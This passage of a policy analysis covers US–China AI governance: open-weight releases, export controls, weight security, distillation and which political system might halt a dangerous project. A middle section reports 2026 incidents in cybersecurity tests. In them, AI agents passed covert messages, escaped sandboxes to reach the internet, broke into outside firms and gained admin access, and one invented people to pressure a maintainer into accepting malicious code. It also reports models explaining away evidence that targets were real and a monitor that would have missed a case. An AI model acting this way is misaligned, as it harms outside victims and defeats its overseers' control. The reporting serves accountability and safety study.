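An attacker may be able to make up the difference by trying more often. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would need four or five attempts to match what the uncut version did in three. Some tasks are surely harder than others, so an attacker could need more attempts than that. But anyone running the weights on their own hardware can retry as often as it allows, and could also train the missing material back in.

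The effect is probably small because hacking has so much in common with programming. A model that can repair code has learned most of what it needs to break it. Removing data might work better for biological weapons, since a model can be excellent at programming without any training in virology. Moonshot's comparison covers only hacking, so it can't confirm this.

Moonshot also had a principle for deciding that 81% was acceptable. It aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The principle would stop an open model from being the first to make some attack possible. But it sets no upper limit, because every advance by a closed American model raises the level that Moonshot may publish. It also treats two equally capable models as equally dangerous, even if one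 is protected by filters and a company that bans abusers.

Even so, Moonshot deserves some credit. It gave up performance that it could have advertised and published results from its own test that made DeepSeek's open model look better. Few developers have released such a comparison. The case shows that a Chinese company will sacrifice some performance for safety when the loss is modest. It is unclear whether Moonshot would have shelved the model if the cuts had failed, since nothing obliged it to.

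Moonshot's restraint may not have been entirely voluntary either. A week before the launch, the Chinese government had proposed export rules that singled out AI hacking tools, so the company had good reason to show that it was paying attention.

### GLM-5.3 in stages

Concordia AI reported on 10 September that Z.ai had tried a different precaution, releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. By 22 October anyone could download the weights, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot also published weights after opening its services to users, about eleven days later for K3 and about twelve for K3.1 Pro.

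A staged release gives people time to find problems while the developer can still do something about them. Outside testers can do serious work in six weeks but can barely start in eleven days. Software companies could also use the six weeks to patch flaws that the model finds. Either delay improves safety only if the developer is prepared to cancel the last stage. Moonshot announced the release dates for its weights in advance, which suggests it treated publication as settled.

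### Washington's mixed feelings

The US government officially favors open models. *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish them, partly so that the world would build on American technology, but left the decision to each company. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, since abandoned, would have imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones.

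The enthusiasm faded when the best open models turned out to be Chinese. Chan's *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* describes a big debate in Washington and Silicon Valley over their dominance. After Moonshot released K3, officials accused the company of distilling it from Claude Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "Open source is not open season on American IP". Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* finds the accusation technically weak, and Moonshot denies it. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days in June and about two weeks in July when K3 appeared, which supports Moonshot's denial. The White House also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

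Some officials have suggested restrictions on American companies that use Chinese models. Lawfare's contributors oppose an outright ban because the models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful against hackers. A ban would do little about catastrophic risk, because the people most likely to misuse a model would ignore the ban and the weights would stay available elsewhere. It might still protect American buyers from hidden flaws in Chinese models.

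The United States has no general rule requiring developers to test a model for safety before publishing its weights. Europe is a little stricter. The AI Act exempts open-weight developers from some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk, so Mistral would have the full set of duties for Large 4 if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

### Beijing's support and its new export rules

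Xi Jinping endorsed open models in Shanghai on 17 July, a day after K3's launch, telling his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China (2026)). Open models win China foreign users and goodwill and spread Chinese technical standards to poorer countries, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Jamestown also sees signs of a future system that would treat open models differently according to their risk.

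Officials have also had doubts. The September safety framework warned that users can strip out safeguards. In July the authorities reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), 23 of them concern AI. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

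The draft sorts AI technologies roughly as follows.

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Export banned | AI that writes and mutates malware; models trained on China's most sensitive data; high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work |
| Licence required | AI-assisted searches for software flaws; the core technology of the most powerful models; advanced agents |
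| Outside the rules | Use through apps, websites and programming interfaces; technology already public through open-source releases or papers |

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, sets out three tests for whether a model counts among the most powerful, and meeting any one is enough: it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten most capable. California's law uses the same number of operations, but it misses capable models trained with less compute, which the third test would catch.

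Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion but qualifies through its ranking. The controls still don't apply to three of these four, because their developers had already published the weights or an open version. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so selling its technology abroad or installing it on a foreign customer's servers could require a licence. Oddly, the rules are therefore stricter for a model that its owner has kept under control than for one that anyone can download.

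The treatment of future open releases matters more. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that officials might check some weights before publication. Such checks would fill a gap that the 2023 rules on public services seem to leave for downloadable weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) presents the draft as a signal that Beijing can stop the flow of open models but isn't doing so now.

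The first releases after the announcement fit that reading. GLM-5.3's weights were public within a week. K3.1 Pro followed on 4 November. It was built on a model well over the size limit and very good at exploiting software.

Some of the commerce ministry's stated reasons bear on catastrophic risk. It wants to prevent "improper proliferation" and attacks on critical infrastructure with AI-written malware, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). But the same list covers solar panels, and the Chinese press presents it as a way to keep core technology at home. Export rules, like Washington's June order, would leave a dangerous model available domestically.

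### Do chip controls encourage open releases?

If chip controls lead Chinese developers to release their models' weights, the controls make AI worldwide harder to govern in one respect, even as they slow its development. A company with few chips can't serve many customers, so it publishes the weights and lets others run the model on their own hardware. It loses some sales that it couldn't have handled anyway, and gains attention, talent and investors.

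K3 is the best evidence that limited access to chips encourages open releases. Three days after launching it, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, but it went ahead with plans to publish the weights. Tech Policy Press lists the difficulty of serving users and training new models on limited chips among the reasons for open releases. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that American restrictions forced China to build a cheap, open alternative "and then give it away". The history partly supports their argument. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) begins its account of China's open models with two shocks in the autumn of 2022, the first chip controls in October and OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT a month later.

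Export controls explain other cases less well. Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral have all published weights without facing any export controls on their chips. Like the Chinese developers, they mostly had weaker sales or weaker models than the leader in the market they wanted to enter, and publishing is a good way for a latecomer to get noticed. Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 closed and Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, although both companies are subject to the same American controls.

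Alibaba and Baidu run large cloud businesses, whereas Moonshot is a start-up that ran out of capacity in three days. A shortage of chips may therefore matter most to small developers. Alibaba was also among the Chinese companies permitted to buy H200s in 2026, and it withheld the weights of its flagship model that year. The theory predicts this, but one company's decision is weak evidence, and Alibaba may have decided that it could charge for a model this good.

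The controls probably encourage open releases somewhat, because they limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve and keep those companies behind. They are unlikely to be the main cause, and lifting them wouldn't necessarily lead Moonshot or DeepSeek to close their models. It would give both companies the chips to build stronger models, which they might also release openly.

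## Security of model weights and serious incidents

A developer that keeps its best model closed controls it only until someone steals the weights. The argument that chip controls make AI safer has the same weakness, because careful states keep their lead only while other states can't get the models and methods behind it.

Testing a model for longer before release gives spies more time to steal its weights. Suppose a company is eight months ahead of its foreign rivals and spends six of those months testing a new model. If a spy copies the weights after one month, a rival has the model five months before the public does, without the finished safeguards.

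### What a thief would get

Model weights are worth stealing because a thief can then run the model without paying to train it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent for processing about 750 words with it.

A Chinese company that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run the model, so export controls would limit how many copies the company could run for customers. The controls would do much less to prevent catastrophic misuse, because a few copies might be enough to plan a cyberattack or design a pathogen.

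The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat, because larger files take longer to steal. Copying Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about three hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take about 13 days, and someone might notice it in that time.

Methods are much harder to protect than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a useful training technique may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and they identify 44 ways to steal such knowledge. Their main remedy is to divide it up so that few employees know the whole method. To guard against theft by the most capable states, a company might also have to restrict travel and remote work, which would slow its research and drive some researchers away.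 A stolen method lets a developer with few chips get more out of them, though it doesn't provide a finished model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report defines five levels of protection for weights, each matched to a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker the defences should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
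| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

SL3 is too low to keep a frontier model from the Chinese state. SL4 might be enough for a model of ordinary interest, but a model that determines who leads in AI would be a top priority for any intelligence service, so it needs SL5.

American developers are probably well short of that. The speaker in *Security*, a FAR.AI talk, notes that companies don't publicly state their levels, but estimates that most frontier developers are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few may have begun SL4. This is one person's guess, but it fits the little that companies have said. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had strengthened its defences against criminals and other non-state attackers, but it left targeted attacks by sophisticated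 states out of scope.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for data centres. No American law requires the programme or compliance with the standard.

None of the leading Chinese developers appears to have published a security level, or enough about its defences for outsiders to estimate one. The Future of Life Institute's index credits Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", and little of the public evidence is more specific than that. One bad sign came from outside the companies in January 2025, when the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories and secret keys open to anyone on the internet. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch.

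Chinese developers that publish their weights have less to protect from theft, because anyone can download them. They still have to guard each model until its release, and Alibaba has to guard Qwen4-Max for as long as it stays closed.

### Thefts, insiders and distillation

The known leaks of leading models' weights came from allied companies. RAND counts one clear case and arguably a second, citing a Meta model that leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company confirmed in January 2024. No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model since then. But the owner might never find out about a theft, because a skilled intruder can copy the weights and leave the original untouched, as SecurityWeek explains.

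In the best-documented insider case, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Prosecutors said he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese technology companies. He had pleaded not guilty.

American companies also accuse one another. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI the next month, and OpenAI said it had no interest in other companies' secrets.

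Distillation copies a model by asking it a great many questions, so it requires no break-in. eWeek's *Hackers Try to Clone Google’s Gemini With 100,000+ AI Probes* reports that Google linked one such effort to actors in countries including North Korea, Russia and China. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers the period up to August, also discusses illicit distillation.

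These accusations come from the accused companies' competitors, and outsiders can't check the account records. Moonshot denies the later charge that it distilled Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. But distillation costs little and is hard to prevent, so it would be surprising if nobody did it. A distilled model is a partial copy that may not refuse everything the original refuses. Distillation therefore shortens the lead without access to the weights, and even an SL5 data centre wouldn't stop it.

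### Models that broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that their models had attacked outsiders. All the cases below happened during cybersecurity tests, in which testers switch off some safeguards to see what a model can do.

| Who reported it | When it happened | How it came to light | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026, with warning signs from May | A security alert on 19 July, by OpenAI's account | 21 July |
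| Anthropic, three cases | From April 2026 | Its own review of old tests, on 24 July | 30 July |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25 to 28 July 2026 | Its security team, on 28 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August |
| Anthropic, a fourth case | January 2026 | A search for records to give outside investigators, in August | 9 September |
| Google | May 2026 | Google learned of it at the end of July | Mid-September, after a press report |

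OpenAI's incident was the most serious, because its agents got past the barriers on their own. Many of them were stuck on test problems that no OpenAI model had solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents left one another messages in a shared software store, used the store to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

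OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the software store, and the staff who repaired it didn't understand what had happened. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back online. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own alert led it to discover the connection.

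An agent with administrator access and an internet connection has some of what it would need to steal model weights, so RAND's security level for insider threats now has to cover AI models as well as staff. OpenAI has not reported that any weights left the company, and it has since tightened access to them.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

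Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and accessed a database of customer or business records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

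The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in its first search, and staff found it in August while preparing material for METR, which is investigating the cases independently. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious. It published the result in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* on 9 September.

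In that assessment, Anthropic also corrected its first explanation. In July it had called the cases closer to an operational failure, since the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been misaligned, because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

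Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One of the company's new monitoring systems would have missed the original case because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real.

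### The British, Meta and Google cases

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

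AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. Later that day it cut off all its users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons. In its report, AISI openly acknowledges its mistakes, including the lack of live monitoring. The incident also shows that a government with strong testers takes on some of the risk it is trying to measure.

Meta said much less. It confirmed on 5 August that one of its Muse Spark models had exploited a security flaw at another company, and it blamed Irregular, the outside firm running the test (Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta promised a full retrospective, but *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called its first statement "very brief and vague".

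Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test run by Irregular. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July and felt that no public disclosure was required. Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal found out and reported the story, about seven weeks after Google had learned of it. Gemini reportedly took no data from the systems it entered (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

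Irregular also built the tests behind all four Anthropic cases. The incidents at these three developers are therefore partly one failure and should not be treated as independent evidence that each company is careless. Irregular evidently had the expertise, since its chief executive co-wrote RAND's report on protecting weights. But three of the largest American developers relied on the same contractor, and none noticed an open internet connection at the time.

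### How the authorities responded

No regulator is known to have discovered any of the companies' cases. The European requests for information, the California lawsuit and the White House's reporting mandate were all reactions to what companies and journalists told officials. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. It argued that "misconfigurations" were unacceptable when the stakes were so high. No such federal law existed by early December.

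ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that the outside research group Transluce also traced failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June, though it would not firmly attribute them to OpenAI. It told the Canadian government only on 28 September. Canadian officials said they had no sign that anyone had compromised their systems.

### What is known about China

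Chinese developers have had similar incidents. Around the end of 2025, a research team linked to Alibaba reported that an agent it was training had, without being told to, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged the activity. The team described the episode in a technical paper months before the American disclosures, so Chinese companies don't always hide such incidents. In August 2026, Kimi K3 also escaped from a test to look up answers online.

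Neither case appears to have involved a break-in at another organisation. There is no public Chinese counterpart to Anthropic's search of its old tests or to AISI's report. Chinese law requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the state, so officials may know of other cases.

### Why a clean record proves little

The number of known incidents depends on more than how safe a developer is, so the higher American count doesn't by itself show that American AI is far more dangerous than Chinese AI. A stronger model can break into systems that a weaker one can't. A company that tests its models for hacking gives them more chances to misbehave than a company that doesn't. The count also depends on whether the company looks for incidents and is willing to publish them.

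An invented example shows how much the last two matter. Suppose a secretive developer has 20 incidents, notices a fifth of them and publishes a tenth of those it notices. Each incident then has a 2% chance of becoming public. If the incidents are independent, the chance that none becomes public is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Someone who initially thought 20 incidents and no incidents equally likely should therefore raise the probability of no incidents only from 50% to 60% after seeing none made public. If the developer noticed 80% of its incidents and published three quarters of those, the absence of public incidents would almost rule out 20 incidents.

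The number of cases Anthropic knew of depended on how thoroughly it searched. It knew of none on 22 July, three on 24 July and four by September, although all four had happened by the time it began searching. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that OpenAI, too, later found that more services were affected than it had first announced.

Public databases also introduce errors. The OECD's incident monitor lists Meta's case twice, in AI-generated entries, so anyone counting entries would count it as two incidents. The entries also differ on the harm done. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered the other company's internal systems.

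Rates are more useful than totals if the tests are similar. AISI found unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and in 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are comparable because AISI ran both models on the same exercises. Anthropic's first search found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but that rate can't be compared with AISI's because most of Anthropic's runs probably had no working internet connection.

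Disclosure also hurts the companies that do it. Anthropic and OpenAI published the most and faced subpoenas and European inquiries, and OpenAI was also sued, while Google stayed silent and avoided seven weeks of bad press. If regulators punish only the incidents that companies report, other developers will learn to search less thoroughly. If a Chinese developer said how many test runs it had searched and let outsiders check, its finding three incidents would be much better evidence of safety than its reporting none is now.

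## Which political system is readier to stop a dangerous AI project

Outsiders know about most of the AI break-ins of 2026 because companies in democracies disclosed them or journalists found out. Defenders of an American lead conclude more broadly that an open society will notice a dangerous AI project and correct it, while officials in an authoritarian state will hide bad news. Some people who fear that AI will escape human control instead expect a ruling party that tolerates no rivals to shut down a threatening AI sooner than a government that leaves the technology to private companies.

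Both arguments are forecasts, since neither government is publicly known to have halted the training of a frontier model because it was dangerous. The order that suspended Fable 5 applied to a finished model, and Chinese regulators can refuse registration only to public services. The forecasts therefore depend on how each state has behaved in other situations, some much more relevant than others.

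### Public warnings

According to Lawfare, democracies have an advantage because courts, companies, researchers, journalists and local communities all help shape American AI policy, while the Chinese state suppresses dissent and gives people little say over the technology.

Events in September 2026 partly support this. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Over the summer, more than 1,000 AI workers had said in a public appeal that safety might require slower development. Within days of Coxon's departure, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and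 OpenAI then scaled back development. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a delay in training in late November.

Coxon's resignation can't have been the only cause, because executives at both companies had been talking about a slowdown since the summer. But the warnings were public, and the companies had to answer them.

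The government was less responsive. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The next day the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium and said AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). So a free society produced the warning, but the officials who could have stopped a project declined to act on it. Elections may eventually change that, since polls show Americans are wary of AI. But voters usually punish a mistake after seeing its effects, which could be too late if a model has escaped control.

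The claim that authoritarian officials hide bad news rests mostly on analogy to cases that did not involve AI. Soviet officials concealed the Chernobyl accident, and in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus.

Chinese debate about AI is also livelier than the analogy suggests. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) finds a growing number of sceptics in Chinese media, policy and science. Many worry about waste, hype and jobs, though some raise safety. Complaining about hype is probably much safer than accusing a particular company or ministry of hiding a danger. A worried engineer in China would have to report the problem privately to someone senior, and would have few options if that person ignored it.

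Companies in democracies hide bad news too. Google said nothing publicly about Gemini's break-ins for about seven weeks, until a newspaper found out. A Chinese newspaper would have had more trouble publishing the story.

### A party that fears rivals

The case for China assumes that the Communist Party's overriding aim is to stay in power. An AI that nobody controls would threaten its rule, and the party can act against a company without waiting for a new law or a court. On this view, the more the party is motivated by keeping power, the more it can be trusted to prevent loss of control.

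Chinese leaders do talk about the danger. Xi Jinping repeated in Washington in September that AI should always be under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned in 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. MIRI, an American research institute, wants to halt the race to superintelligence, so it has reason to welcome such statements. The leaders also give up very little by making them.

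The best reply is that the party might consider AI the ideal tool for keeping power, because AI could monitor officials' loyalty and enforce political conformity more thoroughly than people can. The party's fear of rivals would then be a reason to build stronger systems and to believe optimistic engineers who promised to control them. China already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, so this reply is better supported by evidence than the hope that the party would stop in time.

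The party's leaders would also have to recognise the danger. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) collects answers from a dozen specialists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said that Americans treat every development as a sign of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, is close. China's leaders don't start from that assumption. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Leaders who share that expectation may be slow to recognise a sudden jump in software.

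Chinese developers may be more ambitious than their government. In a leaked transcript from May 2026, DeepSeek's founder said he was devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier on this question, told Thompson that Chinese companies think they can rely on American work on alignment and security. If he is right, the people best placed to spot a dangerous Chinese model are relying on foreigners to work out how to make models safe.

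American leaders would also lose power to an uncontrolled AI, so the motive isn't unique to China. The party's distinctive advantage is how fast it can act once convinced. In Wuhan, the government locked down a city of about 11 million people about three weeks after the police silenced Li. China might likewise be slow to hear a warning about AI and then respond drastically.

### Refusing chips and protecting jobs

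China's economic decisions are better evidence than its leaders' speeches because they require sacrifices. Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 even though Chinese developers are short of compute. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes "a paucity of orders" for the chip as China tries to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

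Chinese courts have ruled in favour of workers whose employers replaced them with AI, and the government has publicised the rulings. A company that can't dismiss its staff saves less money by adopting AI, so it may adopt less of it. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the Communist Party fears unemployment caused by AI and increasingly worries about the public's fear of it.

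Private investment in AI in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. Adding a high estimate of $56 billion for Chinese government funding brings the Chinese total to about $68 billion, less than a quarter of American private investment.

All this suggests that Beijing will accept slower AI progress for the sake of other goals, but none of these decisions was about dangerous models. The chip policy is meant to give China more computing power of its own later, and some Chinese companies have bought H200s anyway. The court rulings protect employees without restricting research. Low investment may be due more to cautious investors or the chip shortage than to official restraint.

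China has also had less to give up by delaying, because its developers are behind. Its government might be less willing to tolerate delay if Chinese companies were about to take the lead. That lead would probably be narrow at first, which would put both countries under great pressure to hurry.

The calls for a slowdown in September were a more direct test, and Beijing's first response was no better than Washington's. The foreign ministry called Amodei's essay "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Zhuang and Sheehan (2026) point out that Amodei had combined his proposal with a demand for tighter chip controls on China, and that the official attacks were mostly about that demand. Many Chinese technical and policy experts were sceptical of a slowdown but didn't reject it, and some influential ones privately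 expressed interest. Beijing may therefore be more open to a proposal that doesn't first require China to fall further behind.

### Loss of control, misuse and abuse by the state

A state can be good at preventing one kind of AI disaster and bad at preventing another. People who ask which country should "win" often treat these very different disasters as one.

| Outcome | American advantage | Chinese advantage | Likely ranking | Main support |
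|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | More safety researchers, and public warnings | Leaders can act fast and may fear a rival power | Unclear | Some evidence on warnings; largely analogy on whether leaders would act |
| Misuse by outsiders | Stronger safeguards at the leading companies | Close policing at home | United States ahead | Model tests |
| Abuse by the state | Courts, elections and a free press | None evident | United States ahead, though by no means safe | Each state's record, plus analogy about future AI |

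A comparison of open models does not support one popular argument against China on loss of control, that training models to repeat official falsehoods will make them better at deception. China's GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, at 14.5%, while the two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss had rates of about 47% and 59%. The gpt-oss models were the only American ones in the comparison, so it doesn't show that Chinese models are more honest in general.

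The party's self-interest does less to protect the rest of the world from misuse. Its police may catch someone in China who plans an attack, but they can't control what foreigners do with downloaded Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Both governments have reason to prevent such attacks. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), Bessent said in May that the two would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

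The power to stop a runaway AI becomes a threat when the state itself is the danger. A ruling party that can order any company to stop a project can also order it to build a better surveillance system, and no court will overrule the party. American courts can block the government, as one did over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, but that dispute was partly about domestic surveillance, so the US government is also tempted to use AI this way.

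A sceptic could reply that an elected president with a decisive lead in AI might use it to stay in power. The sceptic could add that the independence of American AI companies would offer little protection, because governments took control of nuclear weapons and would probably take over any AI project of similar importance. The worry is reasonable, but it rests on an analogy with nuclear weapons and on guesses about how much power such an AI would give its owner.

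A state can only abuse an AI that obeys it, so how likely abuse seems depends partly on how hard AI is to control. Someone who expects AI to obey its owners will care more about who owns it, and has a much better reason to prefer a democracy. If they think obedience is unlikely, they will care most about who would stop the project, and may see little difference between the two countries.

### The same gap in both governments

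A government also needs to know when to stop a project. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries between those who can test models and those who can act, which weakens both political arguments. American officials may be unable to judge whether a whistleblower's warning is right, and a Chinese leader who is ready to stop a project may not know which one is dangerous.

The gap differs between the two countries. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. These testers have both technical knowledge and access to secrets, though only for one kind of danger. China's technical institutes don't appear to have the ties to security agencies that such tests would require.

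A warning about a dangerous AI project may reach the top leader faster in China, because Cai Qi, who is in effect Xi's chief of staff, sits on the commission above the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. But the regulator's head is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, which suggests the system is best at producing warnings about politically sensitive content.

### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

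If neither system can be relied on to stop a dangerous project, it makes sense to improve both. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does, and the two exchange information that helps them do it. The plan doesn't require binding agreements, though they would be welcome.

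American and Chinese officials and researchers would share warnings about new threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen or evading human control. The United States has more experience with this research, while China has more experience running a registration and testing system. The exchange would also show each side how seriously the other takes a risk. Sheehan doesn't expect American officials to trust Chinese assurances, but thinks detailed conversation can reveal whether anyone has done the work behind them.

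A test for a dangerous ability can teach people how to build it. Sheehan would therefore share methods that improve safety much more than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Where technical details are too sensitive to share, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing.

Sheehan also insists that the talks must not trade Chinese safety measures for American chips. Critics quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use the talks as a pretext to complain about export controls. Sheehan would walk away if that is all Chinese officials want.

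The proposal is sensible because it would be useful whichever political system turned out to be better. Its weakness is that the race would continue. If each government thinks it has to keep going, better tests may only give it a more precise estimate of the risk it is taking. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

### Official talks after the 2026 summits

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI. At their September summit in Washington, they added a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. Before their next meeting, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is close to what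 Sheehan proposed.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This extends a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement could prevent a terrible mistake in a crisis, but it doesn't restrict how either country trains its models. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety at the same gathering, while Trump opposed global rules.

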